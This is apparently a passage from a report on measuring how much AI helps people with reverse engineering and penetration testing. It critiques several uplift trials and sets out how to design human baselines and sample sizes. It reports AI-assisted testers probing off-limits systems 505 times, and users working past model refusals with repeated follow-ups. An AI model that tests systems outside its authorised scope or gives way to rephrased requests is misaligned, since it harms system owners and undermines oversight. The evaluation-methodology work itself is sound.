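DAPLab claims that models fail differently from people. Compiler optimisation hardly affected its models' results, which DAPLab takes as a sign that they match patterns instead of working out what the code means. In CREBench, however, models scored lower on optimised programs. The two benchmarks use different programs, models and questions, so each result could be right for its own setting. But comparing how models and people fail requires results from people who attempted the same binaries.

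Adding expert baselines would be a large project. If four experts each spent an eight-hour day on each of the 19 programs, the baseline would take 608 hours. A day on each of the 262 binaries would take them 8,384 hours, more than it took to write the programs. The experts would also learn from one version of a program to the next, so their later times would no longer show how long someone takes when seeing it for the first time. A day may also be too short, since Ceccato's professional teams had thirty days for their protected applications.

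## Trials of people working with and without AI

Measuring uplift requires comparing similar people working with and without AI, which timing professionals on evaluation tasks doesn't do. Three recent controlled experiments in security made this comparison, and their results seem to conflict. In one, AI roughly doubled the rate at which novice reverse engineers came to understand a program but made no clear difference to experts. In another, AI had little measurable effect on people attempting complete attacks on test systems. In the third, penetration testers with AI scored more than twice as high on average as those without it.

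### Two binaries, one with AI

*Decompiling the Synergy* is the only one of the three trials about reverse engineering. Its 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts each had AI for one of two binaries, chosen at random. The experts reported an average of six years of experience, and the novices two. The researchers wrote both binaries for the study, and each had 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of source code. One imitated a server that carries out commands sent over a network, and the other was a file manager that encrypts its users' files.

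Participants had to explain in writing how an outsider could read a protected file. For the server, that meant finding the administrator's built-in username and password, noticing that an attacker could guess an encryption key because it was based on the clock, and working out which commands would return the file. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and agreed on 98% of the individual points.

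All participants read the code in IDA Pro, a professional tool that includes the Hex-Rays decompiler. For the binary they analyzed with AI, they could right-click on a function to get a summary, suggested names or a search for vulnerabilities, or type questions into a chat window. GPT-4o was the default model, and the alternatives, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were from the same period. Participants could not run the binaries or use a debugger, and the researchers left out obfuscations such as flattened control flow, so the experiment tested how well AI helps people read ordinary decompiled code.

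### Two figures for novices without AI

The researchers report that, without AI, experts scored 4.79 on average and earned 0.08 points a minute, while novices scored 3.12 and earned 0.06 points a minute. They also report that novices' rate rose from 0.04 points a minute without AI to 0.07 with it, an increase of 98% before rounding. The two rates given for novices without AI, 0.06 and 0.04, contradict each other.

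The 0.06 most likely comes from all the novices' sessions, including those with AI. Each person did one session with AI and one without, so the average over all sessions lies halfway between 0.04 and 0.07, which is close to 0.06. The scores also fit this explanation. Over all sessions, experts averaged 5.38 on the server and 4.21 on the file manager, with a midpoint of 4.79. Novices averaged 3.79 and 2.46, with a midpoint of 3.12. If these midpoints were also the averages without AI, AI would have made no difference to either group's average score, to within rounding.

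The right figure for unassisted novices is probably 0.04. If it were 0.06, their gain would be about 17%, not 98%. The explanation also means the true scores without AI are unknown, and the gap between experts and novices could have been wider than 4.79 to 3.12. Average solve times over all sessions hardly differed between the groups.

### What the 98% measures

The 98% doesn't show that novices understood more, because points per minute favour people who stop early. A novice whose rate rises from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute might earn the same 3 points in 43 minutes instead of 75, or about 5 points instead of 3 in the same 75 minutes. AI could plausibly affect when people stop, since 34 of the 48 said they were more confident in their solution with AI.

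The scoring may also have favoured AI. Five of the 16 points across the two binaries were for naming a well-known algorithm, such as the AES cipher. AI gave suitable names to 85% of the functions that implemented known algorithms, compared with 66% for people. For other functions, the figures were 57% for AI and 65% for people, a difference that was not significant. A novice could therefore gain points from AI without getting better at finding the flaw that exposes the file.

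Much of the average gain may also come from a few people. The ten best performers with AI averaged 0.17 points a minute, compared with 0.08 for all 48, so they account for over 40% of the total. Five of them were novices. If those five also averaged 0.17, the other 19 novices averaged only about 0.04.

Still, the improvement doesn't seem to come only from the fastest novices. The researchers report an effect size of 0.38 and call it medium, which matches their scale for Cliff's delta, a rank-based measure. If they used that measure, a randomly chosen session with AI would have a higher rate than one without it about 69% of the time. The evidence that AI helped these novices is reasonable (*p* = 0.03), but the size of the gain is uncertain.

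The binaries may also have differed in difficulty. The researchers' table of responses shows that 31 of the 48 participants agreed they were equally difficult and 12 disagreed, although the text says 43 agreed. Both groups scored more than a point lower on the file manager than on the server. Random assignment evens this out on average, but if a few more novices happened to have AI on the server, the easier binary, the gain from AI would look bigger than it was.

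### Did assisted novices match experts?

*Decompiling the Synergy* concludes that novices with AI reached expert levels of understanding per minute, because their rate did not differ significantly from that of experts, whether or not the experts used AI. But a non-significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equal. With only 24 people in each group, a test would miss a difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time. To show that the groups matched, the researchers would have needed to rule out any difference large enough to matter.

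The averages suggest that experts still outperformed novices when both used AI. Novices with AI earned 0.07 points a minute and everyone with AI averaged 0.08, so the experts with AI must have averaged between about 0.075 and 0.10. Clearer evidence comes from the ten people with the lowest rates when using AI, nine of whom were novices. If expertise no longer made any difference, that group would include nine or more novices only about one time in 200. The top ten contained five novices and five experts, so AI may have brought some novices up to expert level while others remained far behind.

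It is also unclear whether novices gained more from AI than experts did. The novices' improvement was statistically significant and the experts' slight improvement was not, but the two gains could still be similar, and testing this would require comparing them directly. The researchers also treated sessions with and without AI as if they came from different people. Comparing each person's two sessions would have removed some of the variation between people and made the test more sensitive.

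The experts' overall gain may have been small because AI saved them time on some functions but slowed them down on others. With AI, they spent much less time on four functions that implemented well-known algorithms, but at least three times as long on two functions with custom logic. Three participants reported that the server had a buffer overflow, a type of vulnerability, because AI had wrongly suggested it. They spent more than three times the average time on the functions concerned. Participants who asked AI to find vulnerabilities more often tended to score lower, though people who were already stuck may also have been more likely to ask.

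### Complete attacks with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which tested whether AI helps people without expert skills carry out a whole attack. The research organisation RAND recruited 157 people on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute and randomly assigned half of them access to AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

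RAND divided participants into skill tiers that included novices and "technical participants", some of whom had a cybersecurity background. The trial measured uplift, but it included no expert hackers, so it could not show whether novices with AI reach expert level. Participants had eight hours for three attack chains, in which each step builds on the one before. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

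On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher than without it for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. Even if the two tiers were the same size and everyone attempted the easiest chain, the 18-point difference could have a standard error of about 11 points. The 13-point difference between the tiers' gains would then have a standard error of about 16 points, so the trial is weak evidence that novices gain more. Still, the results point in the opposite direction to IT Brief New Zealand's headline claim about NeuroGrid, that AI hinders rookies.

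Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so these models, used in this way, did not make the chains easy. But smaller benefits are hard to measure, because a person who gets stuck at the last step counts the same as one who gets stuck at the first.

Novices gained most on the early questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and suggests that AI gave people either the basic skills or the motivation to continue. Such help can barely change how many novices complete the whole chain. Suppose a novice attempting a hypothetical five-step attack has a 50% chance of completing the first step and a 40% chance at each of the other four. If AI raises the chance at the first step to 80% and does nothing else, the chance of completing the whole attack rises only from 1.3% to 2%.

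Novices completed challenges 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These ratios exclude everyone who failed, and neither difference was significant.

The trial tested models with safeguards in place, which may have reduced how much the models helped. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

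### The same challenges with an agent

RAND got very different results when it returned to the challenges with newer AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had solved every one of them in under an hour. Claude Code can run commands and react to the results without a person copying them back and forth. The researchers used it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and running all the challenges cost less than $20 in total.

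They gave Claude Code simple instructions that required no real security knowledge and otherwise stepped in only when a program stopped responding. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That seems likely, though they did not repeat the trial with novices. The result is strong evidence of what AI could do almost alone, but it doesn't show how many novices would install the agent, recognise when a program had stopped responding, or keep going if the agent went wrong.

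Some of the times may also be too short. The researchers saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the target system, which saved time and money. To measure how long an attack takes from the beginning, an evaluator has to reset the system before each attempt.

### Penetration testers with an agent

In an experiment published in November 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Automation*) recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience and paired them mainly by how much experience they had. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI agent (Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model), while the other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in identical copies of a network.

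Experts checked each reported weakness and gave it between 1 and 8 points for severity.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Found a weakness on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Tested systems that were off limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

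The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, so the advantage did not come from a few unusual people. However, the highest score came from someone working without AI, so a group's average can be a poor guide to how well its best members perform.

Assisted testers' reports also contained more errors, but their error rate was only somewhat higher. The experts rejected about 26% of the findings from people with AI and 19% of those from people without it. Unauthorized testing of systems was a larger problem. People with AI made 505 such attempts and people without it made eight, though four assisted testers accounted for 87% of the 505.

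Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once by itself, with the same model and amount of time. It scored 76, above the average for people who used it, but found nothing on the internal network. They interpret this as a sign that people and AI together can get further than either alone. The comparison with people working alone supports that conclusion, but the comparison with AI alone is much weaker evidence because it depends on one run. Seven of the 20 people with AI also found nothing on the internal network, so even if the agent were just as likely to succeed there by itself, a single run would have a 35% chance of finding nothing.

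The recordings do show how people could make a difference. The agent working alone kept attacking one web application, where it found many weaknesses that led no further. One tester's agent got stuck on the same application, but the tester sent it to another one, which was the way in for 12 of the 13 people who reached the internal network. Another tester's agent reported that it had run out of options, but the tester told it to keep looking and it eventually got through. A third tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

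AI may have narrowed the range of attacks that people tried. Two testers without AI reached the internal network through a gateway device. Only one person with AI told the agent to try the gateway, and that attempt failed. People without AI found 16 weaknesses that nobody in the AI group found, including 11 rated high or critical.

The group without AI may not represent how these testers normally work. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 95% of 167 people with penetration testing experience had used AI for that work in the past year. Taking away a familiar tool could make people slower than if they had never relied on it, which would exaggerate the uplift. To measure what current AI adds to normal practice, an evaluator would have to let the comparison group keep the tools it already uses.

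### Who gets useful help from AI

Two smaller studies looked more closely at how a person's skill affects the way they use AI. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 people in a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges. Participants could use CTFriend, a chat assistant that the researchers built on Claude models up to Sonnet 4.5. The study can't measure uplift because everyone could use AI, but it recorded 2,299 messages between participants and the assistant.

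Before the competition, most participants expected to work with AI by trial and error. In practice they more often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". They also rarely questioned the assistant. They typically took 23 seconds to run a command it suggested and send back the output, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions after reading them. One challenge designer thought that some participants had ended up doing little more than passing commands and output between the AI and the computer.

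People with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their attempts to get something done with the assistant, compared with 27% for people with little or none. They also ran into fewer refusals, partly because they worded their requests better. But Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by asking people how many security challenges they had already solved with AI. Someone who has solved more than ten is probably also better at security, more persistent or more interested in competitions, so the difference may not come only from skill with AI.

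Knowledge of security helped people give the assistant useful information. One strong team told it that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, which suggested where to look. People with less knowledge were more likely to pursue a wrong idea for a long time or to ask repeatedly for a full solution. Asking again worked only 13% of the time. But one participant with no security background mostly asked the assistant to explain things, used what it taught in later requests, and solved several challenges.

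*Decompiling the Synergy* found no relationship between AI experience and how much people understood per minute. The interface may explain the difference from CTFriend, whose users had to write their own prompts. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, the researchers had written the prompts behind the right-click menu, and being good at writing prompts makes little difference when a menu supplies them. People used the free chat window for only 75 of their 1,517 requests.

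*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single novice at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. The novice, one of the paper's two authors, was a computer science student with about six years of work experience in systems engineering but none in hacking. After practising on other puzzles, the student used an agent called CAI, mostly running Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to attempt five challenges from a national competition.

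The student solved four of the five. One of them, a reverse engineering challenge rated hard, took four hours. In a survey of 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges, the average time reported for this one was 7.7 hours, but at most four people reported a time, and their answers varied widely. Another challenge took the student seven hours, compared with a survey average of 1.8. The agent couldn't use the debugger properly, so the student did part of the work by hand. The fifth challenge remained unsolved after ten hours and 20 attempts.

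This shows that a technically skilled beginner could solve some competition challenges with a 2025 agent, but not how much the agent helped, because the student did not attempt similar challenges without it. Most of the surveyed competitors had used AI in their work, so they don't provide a baseline without AI. The student's account is more useful for understanding why AI helps beginners. Before the study, the student hadn't known where to start. The agent listed possible approaches and broke the work into steps. RAND's novices may have benefited for the same reason, since their largest gains were on the first questions.

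### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that most of their results can be true at once.

| Study | People | How they used AI | Newest or main models | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Decompiling the Synergy* | 48 reverse engineers | Menu and chat in a decompiler | GPT-4o and others of its time | The same people without AI |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | Chatbots | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | Similar people without AI |
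| Sperisen and colleagues | None as test subjects | Agent working almost alone | Claude Opus 4.6 | People in the earlier trial |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 penetration testers | Agent | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Matched people without AI |
| Tang and colleagues | 41 competitors | Chat assistant | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agents working alone |
| Schachner and Wachter | 1 novice | Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A survey of 29 competitors |

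Differences in scoring partly explain why the novices' results differed between studies. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, people earned a point for each thing they understood, so help with a single function could raise their score. RAND's main measure required participants to finish a whole chain. The same AI could double someone's points under the first scoring method and make almost no difference under the second. The penetration testers also earned credit for each weakness, which makes partial help easier to detect.

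Agents also take over steps that limited people working with chatbots. A chatbot can suggest the right command, but the user has to run it, notice any error and report it accurately. An agent runs commands and reads the errors itself, and it can try many commands in the time a person takes to try one. This probably helps novices most, since they may not know which part of an error message matters.

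The competition that Tang and colleagues studied allows a partial test of how much the agent and the model each contribute. They ran four agents, each with three Claude models, on the same 17 challenges. With Sonnet 4.5, the agents solved between 3 and 12 challenges. The best agent solved only 3 with the older Haiku 3.5, the same number that the worst agent solved with Sonnet 4.5.

The best combination would have come second among the human teams, even though people in the competition could use the same models through CTFriend. Having to direct the AI may have put many of them at a disadvantage. However, the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the comparison covers only one competition.

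Tang and colleagues conclude that people still outperformed AI agents at reverse engineering, but this conclusion depends on averaging strong and weak agents. Human teams solved about 27% of the reverse engineering challenges they could have solved, while the 12 combinations of agent and model averaged 17%. The two best combinations each solved two of the three challenges. The best agent failed the remaining one because the program used a graphical window, which the agent's text-only system could not display, and the agent used up its budget trying to make the program run. It found the flag after its developers told it to read the code instead, gave it a file it had been unable to download and suggested looking at more of the program. This help took far less human work than solving the challenge from scratch, but it required someone who could recognise what had gone wrong.

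Model progress matters too. RAND's participants used models from August 2025, while the models that solved the challenges almost alone were from April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizons of leading models on security tasks double every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would more than triple in the eight months between the two groups of models. Improvement at each step has a larger effect on the success rate of a long chain. In the hypothetical five-step attack, an AI system that succeeds at each step 60% of the time completes the whole chain 8% of the time, but one that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes it 77% of the time.

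RAND's retest changed the model, the interface and the amount of human involvement at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require giving some novices the 2025 models in an agent and others the 2026 models in a chat window. Another useful test would be to give novices the 2026 agent and compare their success rate with the agent's when working alone. If the agent alone always succeeds and novices using it sometimes fail, the remaining obstacle is how people use it.

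None of these experiments set out to test people on deliberately obfuscated binaries. AI alone is less reliable on such binaries than it was on RAND's challenges. The best model on SRE-Bench, whose binaries combine many protections, fully solved 31.5% of them. An agent that fails on most binaries leaves more work for its user, such as noticing that the agent has spent an hour analyzing code that never runs. Experts might therefore gain more from AI than novices do on obfuscated programs, although *Decompiling the Synergy* suggests the opposite for ordinary ones.

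## Designing a valid human comparison

An evaluator comparing AI with people should first write down the claim the results might support, because the claim determines whom to recruit and what to let them use. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers experienced in uplift studies. They distinguish between a control, which is the comparison group within a study that shows what AI access changed, and a baseline, which is an outside reference point that shows how large the change is. A trial can have a good control but no useful baseline. For example, if researchers randomly give half a class an AI system, they can measure how much it helped those students, but not how close the students came to an expert.

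### Who counts as an expert

Self-ratings are the simplest way to identify experts, but people rate themselves by different standards. Years of experience are easier to check, but Zhang and colleagues cite software engineering researchers who warn that experience is not the same as knowledge, skill or motivation. Those researchers recommend testing participants beforehand.

A screening test for reverse engineers could give candidates 90 minutes to recover a key from a small stripped binary with one common obfuscation. Someone should supervise it, since a novice with a good AI agent might pass a test taken at home. The test also has to use a different program from the one in the evaluation, to avoid the circular definition of experts in Mantovani's study.

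People who do well on a screening test are partly lucky, so they will usually be closer to average on the next program. Suppose the natural logarithms of solve times have a standard deviation of 1, and people's log times on two programs have a correlation of 0.5. A group that was 2.7 times as fast as average on the screening test would be only about 1.6 times as fast on the next program. Evaluators should therefore use the test only to decide who qualifies, and time the experts on the real tasks.

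General skill may not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues list six things that professionals bring to the work: skill in reading low-level code, using tools and planning attacks, and knowledge of how protections work, the type of application and the system the program runs on. The companies in Ceccato's study picked hackers who specialised in attacking their kind of software. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, a recruitment notice for its timing study, also offers professionals tasks matched to their skills. Matching measures how long a suitable specialist needs, which may be much less time than a randomly chosen professional would need, so evaluators should report how they matched people to tasks.

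### When students can stand in for professionals

Students are natural participants for a novice arm, but using them in place of professionals is harder to justify. Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable for measuring how much a protection hinders a particular step of an attack, but not for finding the best attack strategies or learning how experts use advanced tools. Because most computing degrees teach little reverse engineering, they reject the argument, which other researchers have made for software engineering, that final-year students resemble junior professionals.

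The researchers start students from the position an expert would have reached by the step being tested. Students might receive a description of the program's design, a Ghidra project with the relevant functions already labelled, and a script for testing suspicious conditions. Before the 2024 experiment, the researchers also taught students to read the odd arithmetic in flattened code and to correct Ghidra's mistakes. The results apply only to the step tested.

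These aids can make an uplift trial understate an AI system's value. If novices start with labelled functions, for example, a system that is good at labelling functions has less to add. Evaluators should leave out any help that the AI might supply, unless real novices would have it anyway. They should give any training to both arms and describe it in the report, because a novice who has taken a twelve-week course differs from one with no training.

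Random assignment can still put more of the strong students in one group, especially in a small trial. Zhang and colleagues found that few earlier studies did anything to prevent this. They recommend a first round that measures skill, like the one they used at Ghent.

### Equal tools, instructions and time

Even if experts keep their usual tools, people and AI should have the same goal, test for success and feedback on wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues' programs printed the user's input as the program interpreted it and reported badly formatted keys, so that participants wouldn't lose time to typing mistakes. An AI agent should see the same messages.

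The number of attempts also matters. An AI system that solves a binary 30% of the time will solve it at least once in three independent attempts 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Comparing that 66% with the success rate of people who each tried once would make the AI look more than twice as good as it is. To avoid this, evaluators can use the AI's average success rate on single attempts, or assign three people to each binary and count it as solved if any of them succeeds.

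Giving people and an AI system equal time is only a convention, because the AI can read far more code in an hour than a person can. A shared deadline is still useful if the evaluator also reports the AI's success at several levels of spending. If at least half of the people can finish within the time limit, the evaluator can report their median solve time without extrapolating.

### Keeping AI out of the comparison arm

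A trial in biology shows how much work it takes to keep AI out of a control group. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without language models over eight weeks. Everyone used laptops supplied by the study. For the group without AI, the researchers blocked language models, email and messaging apps on the laptops and the network. Participants could read discussion forums but not post questions. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in that group admitted using AI occasionally. The true number could be higher, but excluding those four did not change any conclusion.

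Search engines may still show AI answers above their results when evaluators block chatbots. Evaluators could filter those answers out, or replace open search with an offline collection of manuals and reference pages. They should try likely searches on the study machines beforehand. In reverse engineering, they also have to check decompiler plugins, since experts' own tools may include a language model.

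Even moderate rule-breaking can greatly increase the number of participants a trial needs. If AI truly raises completion from 20% to 38%, but a quarter of the comparison arm secretly uses it and benefits just as much, that arm's completion rate rises to 24.5% and the measured uplift falls from 18 percentage points to 13.5. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 180 people per arm instead of 96.

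Some researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested an amnesty after the trial, when participants could admit to using AI without losing their pay, so that the affected data could be removed. Excluding these data is useful as a check, but the main analysis should keep everyone in the arm to which they were assigned. People who turn to AI are probably more likely to be stuck, so removing them could make the rest of the comparison arm look unusually capable.

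The AI arm has to stay constant too. One interviewee reported that a model had begun refusing many more requests after an update, although it was nominally the same model. Researchers can avoid this by using a fixed version or by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Evaluators also have to decide whether to test models with safeguards. RAND's participants used models with safeguards, while Hong's used models without safety classifiers, so the two trials tested different kinds of access.

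Participants also vary in their skill with AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups, so the training couldn't create a difference between the groups. Evaluators could also record participants' earlier AI use and balance it across groups.

### Paying people to persist

A pay scheme can make giving up the sensible choice, as with METR's contractors. Suppose a contractor earns a $200 bonus for each binary solved and thinks that two more hours on the current one would give a 10% chance of success. The expected bonus for those hours is $20, compared with $120 for spending them on an easier binary with a 60% chance.

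Assigning one binary per day and paying for the full session removes this temptation. A modest bonus for success can still reward effort. But Paskov and colleagues note that incentives also give people without AI a reason to cheat, so a larger bonus requires better supervision.

Pay also affects who takes part. In Zhang and colleagues' Ghent experiments, 69% of the class registered when the reward was a €50 gift card, 100% when it was €100, and 78% when it returned to €50. The researchers also changed other things between years, including the recording software, so the reward may not explain all of these differences. Professionals may need a different arrangement. Ceccato's project hired its teams for a month, much as their ordinary customers would.

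Some participants will drop out, and the analysis should include them. In Hong's trial, 69% of those with AI and 55% of those without it completed the cell culture task (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63% (*p* = 0.025). The first comparison preserves the random assignment because it counts people who left as failures. The second could be biased, despite its lower *p*-value, because AI might have influenced who kept attending.

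### Practice and crossover designs

In a crossover design, each person works on one program with AI and another without it. This removes much of the variation between people from the comparison, but practice can bias the result. If everyone used AI in the second session, any benefit from solving the first program would look like uplift from AI. Half of the participants should therefore start with AI, and each program should be used equally often with and without it.

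Even when the order of conditions is balanced, someone who watches an AI system identify a flattened function in the morning may recognise one without help in the afternoon. This learning improves results in the sessions without AI and reduces the measured uplift. A longer break won't make people forget the technique. Evaluators can analyse the first session separately, since nobody has yet worked under the other condition. If using AI might teach lasting skills, separate groups are safer, though they require more people.

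### Private programs and partial credit

New programs are the best protection against people or models having already seen the answers. Zhang and colleagues have published the source code, binaries and instructions from their experiments, so other researchers can check the work, but later models may have trained on the solutions. Evaluators could publish a few sample programs and the tools that generated them, while keeping the test programs private until they retire the evaluation. Participants also need to keep the tasks confidential, because a hint from one person could change the results of everyone scheduled later.

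Because compilers can remove obfuscations or duplicate code, quality checks should cover the finished binary as well as the source. One of Paskov's interviewees suggested using AI agents in pilots, which could reveal shortcuts cheaply. Pilots with human participants are still needed to check whether people understand the instructions.

A pass-or-fail result discards much of what participants achieve. In Hong's trial, only 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% without it completed the main sequence of tasks. With about 77 people in each arm, the trial had little chance of detecting an increase unless AI raised the completion rate to around 20%. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with AI was ahead on 21 of them. This suggests that AI helped people make progress, but the steps are not independent evidence, because someone who never reaches an early step can't complete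 a later one.

For a binary, the scored steps could be finding the licence check, extracting its constants, producing one valid key and writing a program that generates keys for new names. Software can test each answer, so graders don't have to read written explanations, whose style may reveal which participants used AI. Evaluators should set the points for each step before the trial and report each step separately, since a rise in the average score could come entirely from the first step.

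### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that a real effect of the planned size has an 80% chance of producing a significant result, while a useless AI system has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference. For completion rates *p*₀ without AI and *p*₁ with it, the number of people per arm is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

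The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 20% to 38%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.2356)/0.0324, or 96 people per arm.

For solve times, let σ be the standard deviation of the log times and *R* the factor by which AI speeds people up. If everyone finishes,

*n* = 2 × 7.85 × σ² / (ln *R*)².

Halving solve times with σ = 1 requires 15.7/0.48, or 33 people per arm.

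| Effect of AI | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Completion rises from 5% to 17% | 103 |
| Completion rises from 20% to 38% | 96 |
| Completion rises from 20% to 60% | 20 |
| Solve times halve, σ = 1 | 33 |
| Solve times halve, σ = 0.5 | 9 |
| Solve times fall by a fifth, σ = 1 | 316 |

The first row resembles the result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. For the smallest samples, evaluators should add one or two people per arm because the formulas slightly underestimate the number needed.

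A time limit changes how many people a study needs. Suppose AI cuts the median solve time from 4 hours to 2, with σ = 1 and an eight-hour limit. Completion then rises from 76% to 92%, and detecting that rise takes 79 people per arm. An analysis that uses solve times, and treats people who ran out of time as censored, needs only about 34 per arm. If the median instead falls from 16 hours to 8, completion rises from 24% to 50%. Detecting that rise takes 53 people per arm, and using solve times takes almost as many because too few people finish for their times to help much.

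Dropouts increase the required sample size further. If the 20% and 38% success rates apply only to people who stay, and 15% of each arm leaves and counts as failing, the trial needs 121 people per arm instead of 96. A crossover trial, in which each person works under both conditions, needs fewer people. Detecting a halving of solve times takes 66 people in total with two separate arms, but a crossover takes 33 if a person's two log times are uncorrelated and about 17 if their correlation is 0.5.

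To show that novices with AI match experts, an evaluator has to rule out a difference large enough to matter, which requires a different calculation. If the two groups are truly equally fast and σ = 1, showing that novices take less than twice as long as experts requires 33 people per group, and showing that they take less than 1.5 times as long requires 96.

Extra participants can't make up for too few binaries. Suppose AI doubles speed on average but its effect varies between binaries, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the log speed-up. With four binaries, the 95% range for the average speed-up would run from about 1.2 to 3.3, even if thousands of people took part. With twelve, it would run from 1.5 to 2.7. Large variation is plausible. In the biology study, average scores on one coding task were 0.17 without AI and 0.78 with it, while on a test of long-form virology questions they were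 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it.

### When working without AI is no longer realistic

A comparison arm without AI becomes harder to recruit as people come to depend on AI. When METR repeated its trial with software developers, more of them declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The researchers think this made AI look less helpful than it was, since the people who expected the largest benefit stayed away. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how long they had spent on any one task.

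An evaluator could instead estimate the time a task takes without AI and measure only the time with it. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a forum post, proposes this and puts the cost at roughly $10,000 for each new model, or perhaps ten times as much for experts in a field such as cybersecurity. Estimating the time is cheaper than measuring it but less reliable. If the task would really take 40 hours without AI and the estimate is 80, the calculated speed-up is twice the true one.

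A historical comparison group, such as the previous year's competitors in Schachner and Wachter's study, has similar weaknesses because its members may differ in skill and motivation as well as in their use of AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes another option, which METR piloted in November 2026. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody has to give up AI in this design, and counting active time leaves out the hours when an agent works unattended.

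The 1.8 figure is the gain from the newer model over the older one, and the gain over working without AI could be much larger. If an earlier trial had found that the older model made similar people 1.5 times as fast on similar tasks, multiplying the two ratios would give 2.7. The errors would also combine, so if each log ratio has a standard error of 0.25, the 95% range for the product runs from about 1.35 to 5.4. The calculation also assumes that the older model helps people as much now as it did then, although they may have become better at using it.

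Speed-ups calculated from scores can also exaggerate small differences when progress is slow. If people with the older model average 5 points after four hours and 5.5 after eight, and people with the newer model are always half a point ahead, the newer group reaches 5.5 points in half the time, which looks like a doubling of speed. Evaluators should therefore publish both groups' scores over time along with the ratio.

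The right comparison depends on the decision it will inform. To judge what releasing a new model would add, the best comparison is the strongest model already available. To judge how much AI has changed what a novice can do, a study still needs an arm without AI, even if that arm is artificial. Neither comparison shows how people would use AI if they could choose their own work. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of the work, and shows that these can differ greatly. A malware team with agents might analyse hundreds of samples it would once have ignored, and a trial with one fixed binary would miss that gain.

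### How well cyber evaluations report their baselines

Wei, Paskov and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines in 2025 that covers their design, recruitment, execution, analysis and documentation. Nobody appears to have audited cyber evaluations against it. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* has a shorter set of requirements for biology and chemistry that would apply equally well to security. Under this standard, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how evaluators recruited them, performance statistics, the resources participants could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and provide another reference point.

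Some cyber evaluations meet these requirements better than others. CREBench and METR describe their participants and working conditions in detail, although CREBench's main comparison uses different sets of programs for people and models. The UK AI Security Institute discloses how much it relies on estimated times. Cybench doesn't show how many people worked on each challenge, and SRE-Bench has no human scores.

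Evaluation reports in other fields are also incomplete. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that process images. Of the 49 with a human baseline, only one stated a time limit. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the STREAM standard and found that the reports gave many details inconsistently and omitted a few altogether. Most of the missing information would take only a few sentences to supply.

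### A protocol for obfuscated binaries

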